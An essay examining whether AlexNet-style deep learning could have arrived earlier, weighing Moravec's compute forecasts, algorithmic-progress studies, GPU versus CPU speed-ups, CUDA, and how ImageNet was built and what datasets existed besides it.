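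Gwern concludes that there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks win in the 1970s. Introducing convolutional networks or backpropagation decades earlier would have made little difference, because nobody had a computer large enough to benefit from them.

This is convincing for the 1970s. A typical AI laboratory then had a computer that did about a million operations per second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken some 16,000 years. Researchers could have trained much smaller networks, but a network that recognises symmetrical rows of six values would not have won over the field.

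The argument is weaker for the 1990s, because failed experiments at the scale of LeCun's digit reader took little computing time long before 2012. Moravec estimates that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS (million instructions per second) at the end of the 1980s, and that individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS available by 1998. With that increase, LeCun's three-day run would have taken an hour or two in 1998, and a student could have tried hundreds of variations in a few months. Karpathy's results suggest that dropout would have stood out in such a search, yet the Toronto group introduced it only around 2012. The delay was probably due more to how few people were looking than to how long each run took.

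Other ingredients of AlexNet fit Gwern's account better. Karpathy found that the simpler units alone made no substantial difference in the tiny network, but the Toronto team found that they greatly sped up training in a larger one. Experiments at a useful scale were also slow, even at Bell Labs, where researchers in 1993 needed up to three weeks to test one change to a digit-reading network on 60,000 pictures. To save time, people compared designs on small subsets and assumed that the best one would still be best on the full set, which is often false.

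### Moravec's forecasts

Gwern also asks what graph a reasonable person should have believed in the 1990s, when neural networks had no record of steady improvement. Moravec had been drawing one, of the cost of computing, since the 1970s.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. He estimated that the visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate based on the number of neurons in the brain also gave a factor of about a million.

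He expected a million dollars to buy the missing power within ten years. Electronics had become ten times cheaper every five years, and he thought microprocessors would speed this up. But he moved the date repeatedly:

| When he made the forecast | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A million dollars' worth of linked processors | About 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
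| Mid-1980s | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | A home computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec's dates moved mainly because he kept changing his mind about who would pay. He recalled in 2004 that he had first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. When that looked hopeless, he assumed a supercomputer, and later a machine that an ordinary laboratory could buy. His original target was about a trillion operations per second, and the forecast from the end of the 1970s was that a supercomputer would reach that speed about twenty years later. ASCI Red did so on time. But Moravec told Hanson that most supercomputers were at laboratories designing nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency breaking codes, and that AI had never had the money for one.

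Moravec thought this shortage explained decades of disappointment. He calculated that general computing power rose a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. As computer prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines and shared the money among more researchers. Chess was an exception, because computer companies donated their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily until one beat the world champion in 1997.

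Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He also found a flaw in Moravec's argument about speed. If a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow to process ten images a second, it should still be able to process one in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should be able to demonstrate a slow solution if computing power was all he lacked.

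AlexNet helps settle this dispute, and each man was partly right. Once trained, it needs about 1.4 billion operations to label a photograph. A computer doing a million operations per second would take less than half an hour, or perhaps a few hours if multiplication was slow and the 60 million weights had to be read from disk. A computer of 1976 could therefore have recognised photographs with the right program, as McCarthy believed. But the only known way to find AlexNet's weights was to train it, which takes several hundred million times as much computation as labelling one picture. Moravec had compared computers with the speed of a working eye, which leaves out the much larger amount of computation needed to learn to see.

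His forecasts are good evidence that hardware trends were predictable, but weaker evidence about when AI would use the hardware. By his 1998 measure, matching a human brain takes 100 million MIPS. Toronto's two graphics cards had very roughly a thirtieth of that, and his graphs did not indicate that image recognition would improve so suddenly at that point.

### Do better methods pay off only at scale?

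Gwern's trap depends on good methods looking unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues tested something close to this for language models, using designs from 2012 to 2023. They measured each improvement by the computation it saves. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10.

Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a 2-fold gain. In small networks, all of the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they would have expected from multiplying the separate gains. The combined gain was far below an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the same period.

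Much of the difference may come from the switch between two designs. The older LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to one another directly. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy performance target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one that took more computation. The researchers extended these trends to estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models, and 352-fold for an early kind of Transformer at the scale of 2023's models. They warn that a method may look modest until someone uses a lot of computation on it, and that some valuable methods may do worse in small tests.

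The estimates for 2023 are uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, fewer than AlexNet, so the trend had to be extended a long way, and a small error in its slope would become a large error in the estimates. The researchers also admit that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, fitted formulas to published results and reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in how performance improves with scale had contributed very little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the size of the effect to future work, since measuring it would require leading models trained with very different amounts of computation.

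*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and describes an extreme case of it with a formula:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the methods and *T* the training computation. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the computation is too small to use even the old methods fully. If *T* is 1,000, the same change makes the system ten times as capable. In such a world, a brilliant researcher in 1989 could have achieved almost nothing until the machines arrived.

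But the same paper offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they had ever larger computers. If computing power had grown more slowly, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well on small machines. Karpathy's experiment supports this, since shifted pictures and dropout more than halved the mistakes of a network with under 10,000 parameters. So the evidence from 2012 to 2023 does not rule out that better ideas would have made up for some of the hardware missing in the 1990s.

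### A well-funded believer in the 1990s

Suppose a rich person in the 1990s had been convinced that large neural networks would work. Hanson raised a similar possibility in 1998. If computing power set the pace of AI, he asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec answered that moving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the remaining 1% would have given those a hundred times the power, worth about seven years of progress, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the survivors would still be ahead, with ten times the power, which is worth about three years on Moravec's assumptions.

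These figures follow from the falling price of computation. Suppose a breakthrough needs *N* training runs, each costing *c* today, and the price halves every *h* years. Someone who spends *B* a year can afford all the runs in a single year after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*N* × *c* ÷ *B*)

years. Multiplying the budget by 100 brings that date forward by 6.6 × *h* years. Moravec thought that the price was halving every year in the late 1990s, which gives his seven years. If it halved every 18 months, the gain would be ten years. Money can therefore buy time, but each extra year costs much more than the last.

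The formula leaves out the people who come up with ideas to try. In Moravec's simple model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations achieve human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that they could do enough trial and error by then. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed an estimate of how many trials were necessary and how that number varied with the number of researchers, but nobody has such an estimate for neural networks.

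From 1983 to 1993 the American defence research agency DARPA spent heavily on Strategic Computing, a programme that funded new chips, supercomputers, self-driving vehicles and expert systems (programs that follow rules written by people). The results were mixed. Neural networks were not the programme's main focus, so this is only weak evidence about them, but it shows that money and enthusiasm did not guarantee a breakthrough.

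A researcher who believed in neural networks and had sole use of ASCI Red for a year in 1997 could have trained about 19 networks of AlexNet's size. A weapons laboratory was unlikely to grant that access, and with so few attempts, success would also have taken luck. Smaller projects were more feasible. Moravec sometimes ran learning programs for weeks on a few dozen idle workstations over the holidays. At 1998 speeds, that many workstations would have supplied about a hundredth of AlexNet's training computation in two weeks. This was enough for much better digit readers and perhaps for recognising objects in small pictures, but probably not for a result that would have persuaded most computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks.

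By 2004, Virginia Tech's six-million-dollar cluster could have done 100 full-size runs in six months. A determined funder who had also paid people to label a million photographs could plausibly have matched AlexNet by about 2005, seven years early. A large company or government agency could have afforded the machine, but few people with the budget would have spent it on neural networks. Even Moravec, who had argued for more computing power since the 1970s, might not have. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he replied to another commentator that more specialised learning systems seemed much superior to neural networks for controlling robots.

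## Graphics chips and what could have replaced them

The Toronto group did not need a rich backer, because two gaming graphics cards, at about $500 each, gave it roughly a third of the nominal speed of Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster. How much later AlexNet would have come without such cards depends on how much faster they were than ordinary processors and how soon something else would have closed the gap.

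### Why training suits a graphics card

Each layer repeats the same multiplying and adding for every picture. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, collected many inputs and processed them together as one matrix multiplication. The weights form one grid of numbers, with a row for each unit. The inputs form another, with a column for each picture. Here two units process two pictures of two pixels each:

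| | Picture 1: pixels 2 and 1 | Picture 2: pixels 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A: weights 1 and 2 | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | 1×0 + 2×4 = 8 |
| Unit B: weights 3 and −1 | 3×2 − 1×1 = 5 | 3×0 − 1×4 = −4 |

The table's cells don't depend on each other, so four processors could fill them in at the same time. The backward pass does two multiplications per connection, which adds two more matrix multiplications per layer. A convolutional layer also becomes a matrix multiplication if the program first copies each patch of the picture into its own column.

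Matrix multiplication also needs little data relative to the amount of arithmetic. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million numbers, so each number is used 1,000 times. A chip can therefore keep many arithmetic units busy without constantly waiting for memory.

An ordinary processor devotes much of its circuitry to finishing one sequence of instructions quickly. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel (2010), explains that a graphics chip can do without much of this circuitry. The pixels in a game are independent of one another, and a short delay to any one of them is harmless. If the data for one pixel are late, the chip switches to another. Designers can use the saved space for more arithmetic units. The Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 small cores when a typical desktop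 processor had two or four.

The connection between the graphics card and the rest of the computer was the weak point. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that moving data to and from the card could take longer than the arithmetic. They kept all the weights on the card during training and sent the training examples over in large batches. This works for neural networks because every step uses the same weights.

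### Neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

Oh and Jung, at Soongsil University in Seoul, had no software for general calculations on a graphics card, so they expressed their network's calculations as drawing operations. They stored the weights and inputs as textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. A short program called a pixel shader, which normally works out the colour of one pixel, instead multiplied one row of weights by one column of inputs. The colour values in the finished rectangle were the network's results.

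Oh and Jung's network, which looked for text in images, ran about 20 times as fast on an ATI card as on an ordinary processor. But they did not say which processor they used or how well they had tuned its program, and they only ran a network they had already trained. Gauntt's (2010) survey of neural networks on graphics cards describes other early versions that relied on graphics software, including one from 2004 that mixed it with hand-tuned assembly code.

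A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits this way, using about twenty different shaders (*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*). With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as their own program on a Pentium 4 processor. But Intel's library of tuned mathematical routines made the same processor 2.2 times as fast, so the card was then only 1.5 times as fast as the processor. With 200 hidden units, the processor with Intel's library was faster than the card.

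Microsoft's researchers then turned to convolutional networks. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported that the networks ran 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a graphics card. Rearranging the calculation as matrix multiplication and using tuned routines made them 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor, so the card was only about a third faster than the optimized processor version. Microsoft still sought a patent, and the application, *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units* (Puri, 2007), describes the whole training process in pixel shaders.

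None of this work used CUDA, which Nvidia announced in late 2006. CUDA let people program the card in a language close to C, without having to express their calculations as triangles and textures. It came with a new chip design that let neighbouring cores share a small, fast memory. Pixel shaders could not pass results between pixels, so even adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing.

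Few people wanted CUDA at first. Understanding AI quotes the journalist Stephen Witt's account that Nvidia's shares had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, though the financial crisis must explain part of the drop. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Hinton's group used it for speech recognition in 2009, and Hinton told a conference of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, but the company refused when he asked for a free one.

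Researchers now reported much larger speed-ups. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, April 2009) reported that convolutions ran 125 to 150 times faster on a graphics card than in Krizhevsky's own version for an ordinary processor. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) also reported a speed-up of about 100 times. But speed alone did not produce good results. Krizhevsky's network, which had a single convolutional layer, trained in 20 minutes and labelled about 58% of small test pictures correctly, while he had reached 65% with other methods.

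Raina and colleagues at Stanford made a fairer comparison, because they used well-tuned routines on the processor too. They trained deep belief networks, which learn the structure of unlabelled data one layer at a time, and measured the time for a million examples:

| Weights in the network | Two-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 12.9 |
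| 4.2 million | 2,987 seconds | 184 seconds | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 93,586 seconds | 1,376 seconds | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 125,381 seconds | 1,726 seconds | 72.6 |

Most of the rise from 16-fold to 73-fold came from the processor becoming less efficient, though they suggested that large matrices also allow the card to hide memory delays better. The largest network had about 11 times as many weights as the one with 4.2 million. In their timings, the card took 9 times as long to train it, while the processor took 42 times as long. Better software might have recovered some of the processor's lost efficiency. In networks whose units each received input from only a patch of the picture, the card's advantage was about 10-fold.

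Even a tenfold gain changed what a university group could try. The published deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. With the graphics card, they could train one with about 100 million weights in roughly a day instead of several weeks. By 2011 Cireşan's group in Lugano was winning image contests with GPU-trained convolutional networks.

### The hardware lottery

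Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that luck with machines had decided which ideas in AI succeeded. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades and then won. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors had to bring data from memory through a narrow channel, which made large matrix multiplications slow. Programming languages also favoured rival approaches, because Lisp and Prolog, which AI students were expected to learn, suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

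Engineers did try to build more suitable machines. Hooker lists several from the 1980s and 1990s, including the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation project, and says their designers mostly had logic programming in mind. Later chips made specifically for neural networks, such as an analog chip from 1991, were promising but soon disappeared. Each new version needed custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to fund it.

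Steinkraus and colleagues similarly wrote in 2005 that using dedicated hardware for machine learning usually "ends up in disaster". One of them had taken part in or witnessed several such attempts. The hardware was expensive, unreliable and badly documented, and it became obsolete within a few years. Researchers could not share their programs with people who lacked the same machine. A graphics card cost $200 to $500, and because games depended on it, the next model would run the same program faster.

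Hooker's history explains why neural networks did badly on the machines of the time, but it exaggerates the limits of those machines. She writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", but LeCun had done it on a workstation in 1989, and Raina and colleagues trained the same networks on a processor as on their graphics card, only more slowly. The arrival of parallel chips was also not entirely luck. By the early 2000s processors were reaching the limits of how fast a single core could run without overheating, so manufacturers were adding cores instead. Neural networks would have gained from that change even without the demand for video games. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and she does not estimate how long the wait would have been.

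### Rival cards, special chips and processor clusters

ATI, Nvidia's main competitor, was the most obvious replacement for Nvidia. In the 2005 tests by Steinkraus and colleagues, ATI's card trained the largest network 7 times as fast as the basic processor program, twice the speed-up of Nvidia's card. But it stored numbers with only 24 bits, so some of the many tiny adjustments that training makes to the weights were lost in rounding. The trained network made about twice as many errors. Steinkraus and colleagues expected ATI's next cards to have the full 32 bits, so this problem would probably have been short-lived.

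Software was a bigger problem for anyone trying to replace Nvidia. OpenCL, an open standard for programming graphics chips from different makers, appeared only at the end of 2008, two years after CUDA. CUDA had probably sped up its development. Intel was also developing a graphics chip, Larrabee, but repeatedly delayed it.

Special-purpose chips were a much weaker substitute before 2012 because they had too few potential buyers to share the cost of development. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million in recent years. That adds $30 to $80 to the price of each chip if a million gamers buy one, but $30,000 to $80,000 if only a thousand laboratories do. Google and others built chips for neural networks later, after the success of neural networks had created customers for them. Without GPUs, someone would have had to pay for the chips before there was a convincing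 result to justify the expense.

Clusters of ordinary processors were a real alternative to graphics chips, and Google already had one. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. They trained it for three days on 10 million unlabeled pictures to see whether it would learn to detect objects such as faces.

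A year later, a group from Stanford and Nvidia repeated the experiment far more cheaply (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). They trained a network with about 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days, using three machines with four gaming GPUs each. Its best unit for recognising faces was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for guessing. The system had 12 GPUs in total and two quad-core processors in each machine, not the two processor cores and four GPUs that Hooker describes.

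These results don't mean that one card was as powerful as 1,300 processor cores. If each of Google's cores could do 10 billion operations per second, which is well below the peak of the processors in Intel's 2010 study, the whole cluster could do 160 trillion. The 12 cards together managed about 12 trillion. The two groups may have trained for different lengths of time, but a difference this large suggests that Google's cluster, which had to coordinate a thousand machines rather than Stanford's three, used only a small part of its capacity for useful arithmetic.

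Networking was the hard part of using a cluster. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million weights between machines took at least 8 seconds over ordinary Ethernet, although a graphics card could compute the gradients for a picture in milliseconds. At that rate, copying AlexNet's 60 million weights would take about two seconds. The Toronto group updated the weights after every 128 pictures, about 840,000 times in all, so sending a full set of gradients each time would have taken 19 days, not counting computation. The same transfers would have taken about eight hours over InfiniBand, the faster networking that the Stanford group bought.

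A well-equipped laboratory could therefore have trained AlexNet on CPUs in 2012, but it would have cost more and required skills that few neural network researchers had. Coates and colleagues had trouble even with their small cluster of GPUs. Their first program ran at less than a third of the speed the cards could reach, and they had to change the network's structure so that its calculations became ordinary matrix multiplications again.

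More computing power did not guarantee better results either. The Stanford group later trained a network of 11 billion weights on 16 machines, and its best units were worse at recognising faces, bodies and cats than those of the smaller network. A company with a huge cluster still had to find the right method, which for recognising photographs was training on labelled pictures.

### How long processors would have taken to catch up

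Suppose a graphics card does *k* times as much computation per dollar as an ordinary processor, and processors double their computation per dollar every *d* years. After *t* years, processors have improved by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). They match the original card when that factor equals *k*, which gives

longest delay = *d* × log₂(*k*)

If processor performance doubles every two years, it takes 2.6 years to make up a 2.5-fold advantage, 6.6 years for a tenfold advantage and 11.3 years for a 50-fold advantage. Because this growth is exponential, an advantage 20 times as large makes the delay only about four times as long.

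For *d*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. Both rates are for graphics chips, so they are only a proxy for the progress of ordinary processors. Progress is also uneven. In more recent data on AI chips, Epoch AI found almost no improvement in performance per dollar from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as a new generation of chips took over.

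The published values of *k* disagree much more:

| Evidence | Advantage (*k*) | Delay if *d* = 2.07 | Delay if *d* = 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, against Intel's library | 1.5 | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Lee and colleagues, average of 14 tasks | 2.5 | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Raina and colleagues, networks using patches | 10 | 6.9 years | 9.8 years |
| Raina and colleagues, largest network | 72.6 | 12.8 years | 18.2 years |

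Lee and colleagues tested claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. When they carefully tuned the programs for both kinds of chip, the GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times faster than a four-core Intel processor. They worked for Intel, which sold processors and had no competitive graphics chip, so they had an obvious interest in this result. A blogger, mrb, objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that they had compared a two-year-old card with a recent processor. But researchers outside Intel also had doubts. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, pointed to a Georgia Tech paper, "On the Limits of GPU Acceleration", which compared the two kinds of chip on three other computations.

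An average over 14 tasks is also a poor estimate for neural networks. Lee and colleagues included sorting and searching, which need irregular access to memory, while training a network consists mainly of matrix multiplication and convolution. These operations are regular and require a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched, so they suit a GPU well. The true figure for AlexNet was therefore probably above 2.5.

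The graphics chips' advantage was probably also far below the hundredfold gains that some researchers reported, which depended partly on slow processor programs. Intel's test processor had four cores, each able to do eight operations per cycle, and ran at 3.2 billion cycles per second, for a peak of about 100 billion operations per second. Each of Toronto's cards had a peak of 1.6 trillion, about 15 times as high. A reasonable range for the advantage is therefore 5 to 15 times. At one doubling every 2.07 years, that gives a maximum delay of about five to eight years.

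These figures compare speed, but the formula uses speed per dollar, and a graphics card works only as part of a computer. If the card doubles the price of the machine, the advantage per dollar is half the advantage in speed, and the delay shrinks by one doubling time, or about two years.

### Why the real delay would have been shorter

The formula assumes that researchers wait until an ordinary processor can do what the card did, for the same money and in the same time. They could also have spent more or waited longer for each run. Someone willing to put in *m* times as much money or time only has to wait

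*d* × log₂(*k* ÷ *m*)

years. With a tenfold advantage and a doubling time of 2.07 years, quadrupling the effort reduces the wait from 6.9 years to 2.7. A tenfold effort removes it altogether.

Ten times the effort would not have been unusual. Toronto's two cards cost about $1,000, and $10,000 is a modest equipment budget for a laboratory. AlexNet's training took about 11 card-days. If each card did the work of ten processors, the same run would have needed 110 processor-days, which ten processors could have finished in 11 days with a fast enough network. Researchers also accepted long runs. Steinkraus and colleagues reported that training a handwriting recogniser took one to three weeks or more, depending on the language.

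A larger budget is less useful for finding the right design. The Toronto group could try an idea, see the result within a week and try another. A group with slower machines could have tested several designs at once on separate processors without networking them, but it would have waited much longer for each round of results.

Better methods would also have shortened the wait. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 44-fold saving in AlexNet's training computation by 2019, or a halving about every 1.3 years. If methods had improved that quickly while processors improved at Epoch AI's faster rate, a tenfold disadvantage would have disappeared in 2.6 years. That estimate is too optimistic, because AlexNet had attracted most of the people who made those improvements. If methods had improved at half that pace, it would have taken 3.8 years.

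Without GPUs, some of the effort that people put into GPU programs would have gone into CPU programs. Chellapilla and colleagues made their networks two to three times as fast without new hardware by reorganising the calculation. Few researchers had a reason to continue that kind of work once a cheap graphics card offered a larger speedup.

### Without CUDA, and without video games

Understanding AI goes too far in stating that AlexNet would not have been possible without CUDA. Graphics cards would still have been available, and Steinkraus and colleagues had trained a neural network on one before CUDA existed. Chip makers also had a separate reason to make cards easier to program, since games used increasingly complex lighting and surfaces.

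But CUDA made programs faster as well as easier to write. A graphics card was about 1.5 times as fast as tuned processor code in 2005 and between 9 and 73 times as fast in 2009. Faster cards account for part of that increase, and nobody has measured how much of it required CUDA's shared memory and simpler programming. Krizhevsky's 2009 convolution program used the shared memory throughout. With only pixel shaders, his program would have been slower and more complicated, and fewer researchers would have been able to build on it.

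A replacement for CUDA could have arrived some time after CUDA did without delaying anything. Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 2007, even with good software, because ImageNet was not yet available. If OpenCL or a system from ATI had become practical by about 2010, the Toronto group might have finished at nearly the same time. If that had taken until 2012, the group would still have had to learn the new system and write its programs from scratch. A delay of up to two years seems a reasonable estimate if only CUDA is removed.

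Without a market for video games, the loss would have been much greater. Graphics chips would still have existed, because they began in expensive workstations for film studios and engineers. But far fewer people would have bought them, so each would have cost much more. There would have been no Nvidia or ATI cards, and no form of CUDA or OpenCL that a student could afford. The only substitutes would have been ordinary processors, either in a small laboratory cluster or in a large company's data centre.

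Google was the best placed of these. Its researchers were already training very large neural networks on ordinary processors in 2012, so their decision to start had not depended on cheap graphics cards. They would still have had to switch from unlabelled to labelled pictures and find a design like AlexNet's. If graphics chips had a tenfold advantage over ordinary processors, a university group willing to spend four times as much or wait four times as long could have caught up in about 2.7 years. Together, these cases suggest that the first convincing result would have come one to four years later than it did.

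The rest of the field would have taken longer to follow. Rival teams could switch quickly in 2013 partly because Toronto's code ran on a gaming card. If Google had won instead with a cluster of a thousand machines, other researchers might have believed the result but been unable to repeat it. A student with one computer and no extra money would have waited closer to the full five to eight years, minus any time saved by better methods.

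## ImageNet and the other sources of labelled pictures

The Toronto group needed 1.2 million labelled photographs as well as faster chips to train AlexNet, and in 2012 ImageNet was the only public source of that many. Timothy B. Lee concludes in Understanding AI that AlexNet "would not have succeeded" without ImageNet. He is almost certainly right about AlexNet, but the wider shift to deep learning depended on ImageNet only if nobody else could soon have built a replacement.

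### How Li's team built it

Li had the idea in 2006 and moved to Princeton in January 2007. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked* (Schwarz, 2025) recounts that the linguist Christiane Fellbaum had the office next door. Fellbaum had spent twenty years helping to build WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. "German shepherd" and "Alsatian" form one group, which falls under dog, which falls under mammal. Li used WordNet's nouns as a ready-made list of things to find pictures of. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of the 80,000 noun groups, about 50 million in all.

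The pictures came from image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team sent many versions of each query. They tried every synonym, added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category, but most were wrong. *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010) reports that an average of 26% of the candidates for mammals showed the right animal.

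People had to remove the rest. Li assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three people checking every picture, and a speed of two pictures per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

That is 19 years of work without sleep, or about 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. She concluded on her slide that "no graduate students would want to do this project".

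*Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) describes two failed attempts to build ImageNet. The team first planned to use undergraduates. They then tried to let algorithms do part of the selection, but gave up because a collection chosen by machine could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. In the summer of 2008 they discovered Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million in December and 11 million by April 2010. 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

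The workers saw a definition and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. Some did not read the definition, so the team added a quiz. Workers disagreed more about some categories than others. For each category, at least ten people voted on a first sample of pictures, and the team used the results to calculate how far to trust later votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. When a separate group of people checked 80 categories, they found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

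Li wrote in her memoir, which Lee quotes, that the work kept her lab "on the knife-edge of our finances" for two years. Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth, who published their own trial of Mechanical Turk for labelling pictures in 2008, give a rough price. One of their slides, reproduced in a Georgia Tech lecture, lists 100,000 annotations at $5,000, or five cents each. At that price, three votes on each of 14 million pictures would have cost $2.1 million, not counting the rejected candidates. Li's lab almost certainly paid much less per vote, since clicking on pictures in a grid is quick.

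### Why so few people wanted it

Li told VentureBeat that "hardly anybody supported" the idea. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz that prestige in the field came from building models, and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting. The main computer vision conference put the 2009 paper in a poster session instead of giving it a talk. One senior Princeton professor, however, championed the project. This was Kai Li, who worked on computer systems and was already building tools for image search.

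The doubters had some evidence. In Li's own tests on 10,000 categories, the best existing method was right 6.4% of the time, and training one of the methods took six years of processor time, spread over a cluster. But in the same tests, the ranking of the methods changed as the number of categories grew, so a researcher who compared them on just 20 categories might have chosen the wrong one.

This scepticism makes it unlikely that another group was about to build the same thing for the same reason. But Jia Deng, who led the construction, recalled that many computer scientists wanted large collections of pictures to improve indexing and search. For them, the unusual part of Li's plan was using the pictures to teach machines to see. A group interested in search could have produced a suitable collection without sharing her hypothesis.

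### The dataset and the contest

In *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, Li (2010) presented the contest as a complement to PASCAL VOC, a 20-category European contest held every year since 2005.

The Toronto group could train its network with the dataset alone, without the contest. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, which Hinton's group released in July 2012, already reports experiments on the pictures from the 2010 contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers had published the answers to the 2010 test, so the group could measure its error and compare it with earlier results without entering a contest. If the contest had ended after 2010, the group could still have built AlexNet and shown that it was better than earlier systems.

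They would have had more trouble convincing others. Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher and by his own account one of the skeptics, wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had told Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world datasets it already used. Even after the official result, researchers at the Florence workshop argued over whether it was fragile and whether it would extend to other tasks, such as locating objects within a picture. Ross Girshick and colleagues helped settle this within a year or two by adapting AlexNet to locate objects in PASCAL VOC's pictures. Without the 2012 contest, many researchers might have waited for that kind of confirmation before switching. That suggests the field's switch would have been delayed by up to a year, and the first result by little or nothing.

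Without ImageNet, the field would still have had a respected contest in PASCAL VOC, but that contest had too few pictures to train a network of AlexNet's size from scratch.

### What else existed

The number of weights per training picture gives a crude idea of how easily a network could memorise its examples. For AlexNet's 60 million weights, the main collections compare as follows:

| Collection | Pictures | Categories | Weights per picture | Could AlexNet have learned from it without mostly memorising? |
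|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 9,000 | 101 | 6,700 | No |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 21,738 | 20 | 2,800 | No |
| LabelMe | 30,000 | About 200 | 2,000 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 1,000 | Doubtful, and the pictures are tiny |
| ImageNet contest | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 50 | Yes, with dropout and altered copies |
| Company face collections | 4.4 million and 260 million | Individual people | 14 and 0.2 | Yes, but only for faces |
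| Tiny Images | 80 million | About 80,000 | 0.75 | Possibly, but most labels are wrong |

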